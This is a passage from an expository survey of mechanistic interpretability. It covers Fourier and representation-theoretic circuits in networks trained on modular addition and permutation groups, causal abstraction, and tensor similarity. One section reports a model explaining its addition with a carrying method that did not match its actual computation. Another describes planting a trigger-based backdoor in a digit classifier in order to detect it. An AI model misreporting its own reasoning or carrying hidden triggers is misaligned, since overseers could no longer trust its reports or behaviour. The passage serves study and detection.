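$$\cos\omega(a+b-c) = \cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c.$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$. Sums of $p$ or more need no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the number 3 is at (−0.901, 0.434) and 6 is at (0.623, −0.782). The first formula gives −0.561 + 0.339 = −0.222, and the second gives 0.270 + 0.705 = 0.975. Apart from rounding, this is the position of the number 2. The scores for all seven answers, at each of the three different frequencies, are:

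| Answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency is enough to pick out 2, but using several makes it stand out much more, since their waves all peak together only at the right answer. This matters more when $p$ is large. With $p = 113$ and a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the result.

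### The same algorithm in a transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

The researchers first wrote the model's embedding table as a sum of sines and cosines. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later steps used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we give these five frequencies equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, so five frequencies are enough to pick out the correct answer.

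They then looked for the addition formulas. The matrix that turns neurons into scores was almost entirely made of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and what was left over had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Each pattern reads the neurons along one direction. For the cosine of frequency 14, the neurons' activity along that direction was close to

$$44.6\cos\omega a\cos\omega b - 43.6\sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$

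which is nearly 44 times the first addition formula. Across the ten directions, the formulas explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

Interventions confirmed that the model relies on these directions. When the researchers kept only the neurons' activity along the ten directions, the loss halved, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $1.2\times10^{-7}$. When they removed that activity and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores also clearly raised the loss. Deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the scores was mostly noise left over from training.

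*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) applies the same approach to a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, and reports the Fourier algorithm there too. Interventions on the weights linked the frequencies to the network's accuracy.

### Clocks and pizzas

The second step of the algorithm multiplies cosines and sines together. Attention can multiply, because it scales values by weights that themselves depend on the input. But a feed-forward step with ReLUs has no direct way to do so. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks avoid the multiplication. They called the algorithm above the "clock" and proposed an alternative, the "pizza", which starts by adding the two points on the circle:

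$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ is the position of $a$. The result points along half the angle we want, or in the opposite direction. Doubling the angle gives the right answer in both cases, and a network can roughly double an angle using absolute values, since $|\cos\varphi| - |\sin\varphi|$ rises and falls with $\cos 2\varphi$. ReLUs can easily compute absolute values, because $|t| = \max(0,t) + \max(0,-t)$.

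For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the two points add up to (−0.28, −0.35). Doubling the angle in this way, with a matching formula for the sine, gives (−0.07, 0.39). This vector points at 100 degrees, close to the number 2 at 103 degrees. For 1 + 1, the same calculation gives a vector in the same direction that is 4.5 times as long. A pizza network with one frequency therefore gets both sums right, but with much higher confidence for 1 + 1.

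Because of this difference, the two algorithms can be told apart by their outputs alone. The pizza's scores are the clock's scores multiplied by $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$, so they depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. On a twelve-hour clock with $k=1$, the factor is zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, and the pizza algorithm fails completely on them unless it also uses other frequencies.

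Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. When they isolated one circle at a time in a transformer with fixed, uniform attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. A single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, and three circles together gave 91.4%. A transformer with ordinary, learned attention looked much more like the clock algorithm. Its scores for correct answers depended far less on the distance between $a$ and $b$.

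In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues challenged this division. They started from an observation about first-layer neurons, that before the ReLU each one computes approximately

$$\cos(\omega a + \varphi_L) + \cos(\omega b + \varphi_R)$$

for some shifts $\varphi_L$ and $\varphi_R$. If the two shifts are equal, the addition formula turns this into

$$(\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b)\cos\varphi - (\sin\omega a + \sin\omega b)\sin\varphi.$$

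All neurons with that frequency then depend only on the two sums in brackets, which are the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$. This vector lies in a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. The researchers proved that if the shifts are instead independent, the neurons preserve all four coordinates of $E_a$ and $E_b$, and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

They trained hundreds of networks and found discs with both kinds of attention. They also found a disc in the network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of a clock. Tori appeared in a different design, which places the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

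The theorem covers the first layer and assumes that neurons have the simple form above, as observed in trained networks. The networks can still differ after that layer, for example in how strongly the scores depend on $a-b$. Whether two such networks run "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail a correct explanation must include.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all of these networks may be described more abstractly as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency similarly narrows down the answer, and only one answer fits all the frequencies. The number of frequencies needed grows like the logarithm of $p$.

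### From circles to permutations

The integers modulo $p$ form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Here $ab$ means "do $b$, then $a$", and the order usually matters.

Matrices can represent a group in which the order of multiplication matters, but rotations of a circle cannot. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every element so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. It is irreducible if its matrices do not all preserve the same smaller, nonzero subspace. Irreducible representations play the role for these groups that frequencies play in addition.

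For example, the six rearrangements of three objects are also the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which gives each of them a 2 × 2 matrix. Let $a$ and $b$ be two of the reflections:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

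The product is a rotation by 120 degrees. We identify it by scoring each candidate $c$ with the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix $\rho(ab)\rho(c)^{-1}$. When $c = ab$, this matrix is the identity and the score is 2. The other two rotations score −1, and the three reflections score 0. For addition modulo $p$, the score is $2\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case of this method.

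A classical theorem lists all the building blocks available. The group algebra $\mathbb{C}[G]$, which consists of all formal sums of group elements with complex coefficients, splits into one block of matrices for each irreducible representation:

$$\mathbb{C}[G] \cong M_{d_1}(\mathbb{C}) \oplus \dots \oplus M_{d_r}(\mathbb{C})$$

Here $r$ is the number of irreducible representations, and $M_{d_i}(\mathbb{C})$ is the set of complex $d_i \times d_i$ matrices. The squares of the sizes $d_1, \dots, d_r$ add up to $|G|$, the number of elements in the group. For addition modulo 7, there are seven blocks of size 1. One is trivial, and the other six form three pairs, one for each frequency in the table. For $S_5$, the sizes are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120. One block of size 1 is trivial, and the other is the sign, which depends only on whether a rearrangement takes an even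 or odd number of swaps.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks trained to compose the elements of a group do so by multiplying matrices that represent those elements. They studied a network with one hidden layer trained on $S_5$, the group of permutations of five objects. Two representations, the sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of its 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 to the sign, and 2 were always off. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard representation of the product $ab$ raised the loss from about $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, while deleting the corresponding part for the sign raised it only to 0.0009.

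### Two explanations of the same neurons

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. In their account, each neuron helps check a simple fact about the product, such as whether $ab$ moves object 1 to place 5.

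To check whether $b$ followed by $a$ moves object 1 to place 5, assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. Then compare the value of the place to which $b$ moves object 1 with the value of the place from which $a$ moves things to place 5. The difference is zero if the two places are the same. Otherwise it is positive or negative, and two ReLU neurons can detect both cases. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of object and place, and together they identify the rearrangement. The set of rearrangements that pass one check is called a coset.

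Across 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, over 99% of neurons had values that depended at least partly on cosets. Three experiments on the $S_5$ networks then tested predictions of the coset account. Reversing the sign of only one of the two inputs to the neurons should stop the two inputs from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should make the checks cleaner, and the loss fell even though the networks had not been trained with an absolute value. The matrix account does not predict this result.

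Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts because the two algorithms can give the same scores, up to a constant. Suppose a network scores $c$ by counting the objects that $ab$ and $c$ move to the same place. This count is the trace of a permutation matrix, and it always equals 1 plus the trace in the standard representation, which a network can compute by multiplying 4 × 4 matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that brings the accounts closer together. In the standard representation, every rearrangement permutes five evenly spaced vectors $u_1, \dots, u_5$ in four dimensions, one for each place. Projecting them onto a direction $t$ gives five values $t \cdot u_m$, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. The neuron for object $i$ and place $j$ computes

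$$\max\left(0,\; u_j \cdot \rho(a)\,t - t \cdot \rho(b)\,u_i\right),$$

and its contribution to the score of $c$ is this activation times $-\,u_j\cdot\rho(c)u_i$. If $ab$ moves $i$ to $j$, the two terms cancel and the neuron is silent. If it is active, it counts most heavily against those $c$ that do move $i$ to $j$. The representation thus supplies the vectors, and the network uses them as labels for places.

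Using this account, the researchers proved that 45% of the trained $S_5$ networks were at least 95% accurate, three times faster than by trying every input. They could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations.

### Where symmetry forces the structure

The trace formula provably gives the right answer if the chosen representations distinguish all group elements. Trained networks have been observed to use something like it, and several results narrow the gap between this observation and the theorem.

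Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem, cited by Wu and colleagues, about networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Among these networks, the one that separates right from wrong answers by the largest margin must have the structure that Chughtai and colleagues observed. The theorem does not by itself show that training reaches this network.

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves another theorem, based on symmetry, about networks whose input is a function on a finite group, such as a brightness value for each position on a ring. As Levine explains, the theorem assumes that shifting the input by any group element leaves the output unchanged, and that the network's function determines its weights up to a change of basis at each neuron. The weights of each neuron then form an irreducible representation of the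 group, up to a fixed linear map. If the weights are also orthonormal, they make up the full Fourier transform on the group, and one can recover the group's multiplication table from them.

The theorem assumes that the network already has the symmetry. The networks trained on $S_5$ receive two separate elements and have no built-in symmetry, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used symmetry to predict where training on a group will end up. An embedding gives each of the $|G|$ elements a vector, so each coordinate of the embedding is a list of $|G|$ numbers. Multiplying every element by a fixed one, on the left or right, reorders the list. Jeong and colleagues showed that the only orthogonal projections that respect all these reorderings are sums of the projections onto whole blocks,

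$$P_\rho = \frac{d_\rho}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \overline{\chi_\rho(g)}\,R(g),$$

where $d_\rho$ is the size of the matrix $\rho(g)$, $\chi_\rho(g)$ is its trace, and $R(g)$ is the matrix that reorders the list. A network also needs blocks that together tell all elements apart. In $S_5$, the smallest choices that do this are the two blocks of size 4. Each takes up 16 of the 120 dimensions.

Gradient descent does not have to respect the symmetry, so the prediction could have failed. But in 20 ordinary training runs, the median network ended with 90.5% of its embedding's squared length in the predicted subspace, compared with 13.3% at random.

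The researchers also proved a limit on networks without the right blocks. If a network receives only the sign of each input, it can compute the sign of the product but can't determine which of the 60 rearrangements with that sign is correct, so its accuracy over all pairs cannot exceed 1/60. This limit holds for any network with these inputs, regardless of its depth or training time. In one version of this test, the researchers calculated in advance that such a network would get exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, and all ten networks did.

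### An open problem about which representations appear

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on $S_5$, changing only the random seed. The sign and standard representations appeared most often. The other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Levine's next problem is to find a theory of how often each representation appears.

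**MAIS-05, the representation theory of learned circuits.** A network with one hidden layer of fixed width is trained to multiply elements of a finite group $G$. Its initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and it is trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct product plus weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The irreducible representations visible in the trained network's outputs form a random subset of those of $G$. The problem is to find the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the strength of the weight decay.

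If a network is trained on the whole table for addition modulo a prime, or on a random part of it, every nonzero frequency is equally likely to appear. This is because multiplying every number by the same nonzero number only relabels the table, and the distribution of initial weights does not depend on the labels. Such relabellings can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. This symmetry does not determine how many frequencies appear or which ones occur together.

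Symmetry does not help explain which representations a network learns for $S_5$, because every relabelling that preserves the multiplication table also preserves each representation. A preference for small weights does not explain it either, since Chughtai and colleagues found that the less common four-dimensional representation performs better than the standard one for the same total weight. An explanation will probably require analysing the training process itself.

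Jeong and colleagues came closer in November 2026 but did not solve the problem. Their theory leaves the two four-dimensional blocks tied, but the same block won in all 20 of their runs, and they could not explain why. When they changed the initial weights so that 15% of the embedding's squared length lay in the other block, that block won in three of ten runs, and at 18% it won in all ten. They used a different training algorithm from the one in MAIS-05 and did not calculate probabilities.

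Levine connects the problem to safety through the question of which algorithm training selects when several fit the data well. If mathematicians could predict which representations a network will learn, they would have a small, exact example of such a prediction.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers study small networks partly because they hope the findings will transfer to large ones. This hope rests on what Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. The group experiments support a weak version of it. Chughtai and colleagues found circuits from one family in all their networks, but the specific circuits varied with the random seed, so a researcher who has explained one network still has to examine the next.

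Language models pose a harder problem because nobody has a list of the representations they could use. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a sparse network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers, using features that people can often interpret. For one prompt at a time, they hold the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed, so that the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. They draw these contributions as a graph and prune it. Error terms represent what the sparse network fails to reproduce.

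We can do this by hand for the toy model of verb agreement. On "keys near table", the first coordinate at the last position is 2 after the attention step. This is the sum of 4 from "keys", 0 from "near", −1 from "table" and −1 from the starting vector. The graph correctly shows that "keys" pushes the model towards "are". It does not show why "keys" has the largest attention weight, because we held the attention weights fixed. The graphs for real models have the same limitation.

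A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the sum and another to compute its last digit by addition modulo 10, where 6 plus 9 gives 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its explanation did not match its computation.

The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, so they checked the main mechanisms it showed by changing features in the original model. A graph for 36 + 59 also explains only that sum, whereas the formulas of Nanda and colleagues cover all 12,769 pairs of inputs.

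In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as much of the model as they could without losing its ability to do it.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two neurons in the first layer, one that detects quotation marks and one that distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head later copies the type of mark to the end of the text. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

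The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model, but those results were preliminary.

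## What makes an explanation of a model correct

Researchers who studied the same kind of network trained on permutations reached two explanations, that it multiplies matrices and that it checks cosets. To choose between explanations like these, we need to know what relation must hold between a network and an algorithm for the algorithm to explain the network. There are three main candidates:

- The algorithm gives the same output as the network on every input.
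- The two also give the same output when we change matching steps in the middle of both computations.
- The algorithm is a shorter description of the network that keeps its behaviour.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement on outputs "behavioural faithfulness". This is a weak requirement. A table of the right answers to every input meets it for every network that answers correctly, so the table can't show how any of them works.

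### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines exactly what it means for the network and the algorithm to agree under interventions. It treats both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention $i$ overrides some of the rules and fixes those variables at chosen values.

To compare a network $\mathcal{L}$ with an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, we need an alignment, which has two parts:

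- Each variable $X$ of the algorithm gets its own group of variables in the network. The groups do not overlap, and some of the network's variables may be left over.
- For each $X$, a function $\pi_X$ translates the values in its group into a value of $X$. Every value of $X$ must be the translation of something.

Together, these functions translate states of the network into states of the algorithm. Call this translation $\tau$. An intervention $i$ that fixes whole groups in the network corresponds to an intervention $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

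$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every such $i$, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state that the network reaches under the intervention. In other words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we get the same answer.

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They replace a group of activations in the network's run on a "base" input with the values from its run on a "source" input, and then do the same with the matching variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

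### One network and two algorithms

The exclusive or of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two ways to compute it:

- The "not both" algorithm computes $P$ = "$a$ or $b$" and $Q$ = "$a$ and $b$". It answers 1 if $P = 1$ and $Q = 0$.
- The "exactly one" algorithm computes $R$ = "$a$ but not $b$" and $S$ = "$b$ but not $a$". It answers 1 if either of them is 1.

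Now take a network with four neurons, two of which happen to follow the same rule:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0, b-a), \quad h_3 = \max(0, a+b-1), \quad h_4 = \max(0, a+b-1)$$

Its score is $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - h_4$, and it answers 1 if $y$ is above ½.

For the "not both" algorithm, let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ form the group for $P$, with $P = 1$ if any of them is 1, and let $h_4$ stand for $Q$. For the "exactly one" algorithm, let $h_1$ stand for $R$, and let $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ form the group for $S$, with $S = h_2$. We can flip any of these variables by copying its group from a run on a suitable other input. The network's scores are then:

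| Input $(a, b)$ | No change | Flip $P$ | Flip $Q$ | Flip $R$ | Flip $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, on (1, 1) both $h_3$ and $h_4$ are 1, and the score is 0. Copying $h_4$ from a run on (0, 0) changes $Q$ to 0 and raises the score to 1. The "not both" algorithm also outputs 1, because $P$ is still 1. The other entries match in the same way. Interventions on two variables at once match too, because the score always equals $P - Q$ under one alignment and $R + S$ under the other.

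Both algorithms are therefore constructive abstractions of this network, and both account for all four neurons. Even one algorithm can be located in the network in more than one way, since we could move $h_3$ and $h_4$ from the group for $S$ to the group for $R$. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that alignments between a given pair of models are not unique in general.

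The test can still reject a wrong explanation that agrees with the network on every input. Another way to compute exclusive or is to copy $a$ and check whether the copy differs from $b$. Only $h_1$ changes between the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), so any group that stores $a$ must include $h_1$. If we copy such a group from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), the score is at least 1 and the network answers 1. The algorithm would compare 1 with 1 and answer 0, so the test rejects it.

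### Counting the explanations of a trained network

The network above was built to have two explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for multiple explanations in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed exclusive or (XOR) perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons feeding into it, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, they tested just two candidates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the candidates' intermediate steps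 under interchange interventions. Both candidates had perfect matches, 159 in total after the researchers discarded redundant ones.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four gates.

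These counts treat two explanations as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, as when we moved $h_3$ and $h_4$. They are also a poor guide to language models, whose circuits nobody can enumerate. The closest evidence is from a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone have 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers have at least one valid circuit.

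Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same model depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that we could accept explanations that predict and control behaviour, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. In the exclusive-or experiment, all the explanations agree about the outputs, so any of them will do for predicting those outputs. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing the network has to choose which neurons to change. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different algorithm because it uses one more neuron.

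### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Groups of neurons are too restrictive for most networks, because a feature is often a direction that involves many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map $\varphi$ to the activations and group the new coordinates instead. In distributed alignment search, they choose an algorithm in advance and train $\varphi$, usually a rotation, so that the network matches the algorithm under interchange interventions.

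Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They built one network by hand to follow the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results. A program confirmed that the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of this network. In a trained network, the algorithm was not apparent from the weights, but a learned rotation revealed a match with it.

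The definition does not require $\varphi$ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function, then under interchange interventions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs give different activations at every layer, that activations at each layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

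This happens in our small network. Its activations on (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Let $\varphi$ exchange the points (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) and leave every other point alone. The first new coordinate is then $a$ and the second is $b$. Copying the first coordinate from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which $\varphi^{-1}$ turns into the network's normal activation for (1, 1). The network outputs 0, and the "copy and compare" algorithm passes this test and all the others. But it was $\varphi$ that separated $a$ from $b$, so in effect we decoded the input, changed it and ran the network on the new input.

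In experiments, Sutter and colleagues learned such maps even for networks that cannot do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on texts in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model should predict the recipient's name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible enough $\varphi$, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in models with random weights.

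*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older debate in philosophy about what it takes for a system to implement a computation. If the conditions are too loose, every system implements every computation. The theorem shows that causal conditions, which people had presumed would prevent this, are not enough if the translation is unrestricted.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out "copy and compare" in our network. Any linear $\varphi$ splits an activation into a part that we copy and a part that stays, and the score is the sum of their contributions. If we copy from (1, 0) into (0, 1), and then do the reverse, the two hybrids together contain both parts of both activations, so their scores add up to 1 + 1 = 2. But the algorithm predicts the answer 0 both times, which would require both scores to be at most ½.

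In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely than the accuracy of flexible maps did. However, it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Allowing only linear maps also presupposes that the features are linear, which is part of what researchers want to find out. This restriction does not make explanations unique either, since the "not both" and "exactly one" algorithms fit our network without any map.

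Another reply is to test the map on new cases. This is a useful check because a map that has captured how the model works should also work on new names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. But when the names were the same, the maps worked on new texts, even in random models. The test therefore requires a judgement about how different the new cases must be.

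### Tensor similarity

A related problem is deciding when two networks compute the same function, such as a model and a simplified version meant to explain it, or one model before and after further training. Two networks can agree on a sample of inputs and still differ on others. Their weights can also differ when the function is the same, because reordering the neurons changes the weight matrices but not the function.

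Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid both problems for networks whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. A typical layer of this kind multiplies two linear functions together instead of applying a ReLU:

$$f(x) = D\big((L\tilde{x}) \odot (R\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the input with a 1 added to it, $D$, $L$ and $R$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The tensor similarity of two such networks $f$ and $g$ is the cosine of the angle between them as functions, averaged over normally distributed inputs:

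$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|g(x)\|^2}}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

For polynomials, one can calculate these averages exactly from the weights, layer by layer, without running the networks on any data. The similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

The polynomials $f = a(1-b) + b(1-a)$ and $g = (a-b)^2$ both compute exclusive or on all four binary inputs. For independent standard normal $a$ and $b$, the averages of $fg$, $f^2$ and $g^2$ are 4, 6 and 12, so their tensor similarity is $4/\sqrt{72} \approx 0.47$. Tensor similarity therefore detects a difference that no test on the four binary inputs could find.

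However, tensor similarity does not distinguish the two algorithms. The polynomial $f$ is the "exactly one" algorithm written as $R + S$. Writing the "not both" algorithm as $P - Q$, with $P = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$ and $Q = ab$, gives $a + b - 2ab$, which equals $f$, so the similarity is 1. Tensor similarity is a much stricter version of "same outputs", but it does not determine which internal steps produce those outputs.

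That is still useful for finding hidden behaviour. The researchers trained a one-layer model to read digits in photographs of house numbers, then trained it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. This worked on 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. They saved versions of the model throughout training and measured how much less similar versions were across the change than on the same side of it:

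| Measure | Drop in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and indicated which digit was affected, though it needed an earlier version of the model for comparison. The guarantee also applies only to a similarity of exactly 1, and a difference confined to very rare inputs might lower the score only slightly.

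Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also followed a one-layer model as it learned modular addition and a two-layer attention-only transformer as it learned to predict text. Most current language models use functions that are not polynomials, so the method does not apply to them. The researchers cite evidence that polynomial models can perform about as well as ordinary ones, but developers would have to adopt that design before the method could be applied to their models.

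### The length of a faithful description

Gauderis and colleagues develop the idea that a good explanation is a short description. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, where each box computes a function. An explanation assigns a meaning in human terms to each box. It is "compositionally faithful" if we can reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, to within a chosen error. If the reconstruction is exact, combining the reconstructed functions reproduces the behaviour of the whole model.

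Among faithful explanations, they prefer the one that takes the fewest bits to describe. The total length has three parts:

$$L = L(\text{diagram}) + \sum_{\text{boxes } f} L(f) + L(\text{interpretation})$$

The last term is the number of bits needed to describe how the functions translate into human terms. $L$ is provably an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. By this measure, splitting a model into simpler parts improves the explanation if it removes more bits from the diagram and boxes than it adds to the interpretation.

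Their worked example is a classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire. A single 4 × 64 matrix with one input wire and one output wire takes 2,048 + 48 = 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three connected matrices reduces the total to 1,824 bits. Removing an unneeded connection between the parts for animals and colours reduces it to 1,744 bits, and a person can then study the two parts separately. They calculated this by hand for an invented model and did not test the method on a trained one.

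Counting the bits needed to describe an interpretation would penalise complicated maps like those in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, because a map that encodes many special cases needs many bits. But this number depends on what the person already understands, and nobody has a standard way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore mostly compress the diagram and boxes. They show that this always improves the explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret, but the main difficulty is finding such a code.

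A shorter description can also be less faithful under interventions. In our exclusive-or network, $h_3$ and $h_4$ always cancel, so $y = h_1 + h_2$ is a shorter description that gives the same output on every input. But setting $h_4$ to 0 on (1, 1) changes the real network's answer from 0 to 1, which the shorter description cannot explain. The framework lets the user choose whether to measure errors only on normal data or also on data from interventions.

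### Validating an explanation of a language model

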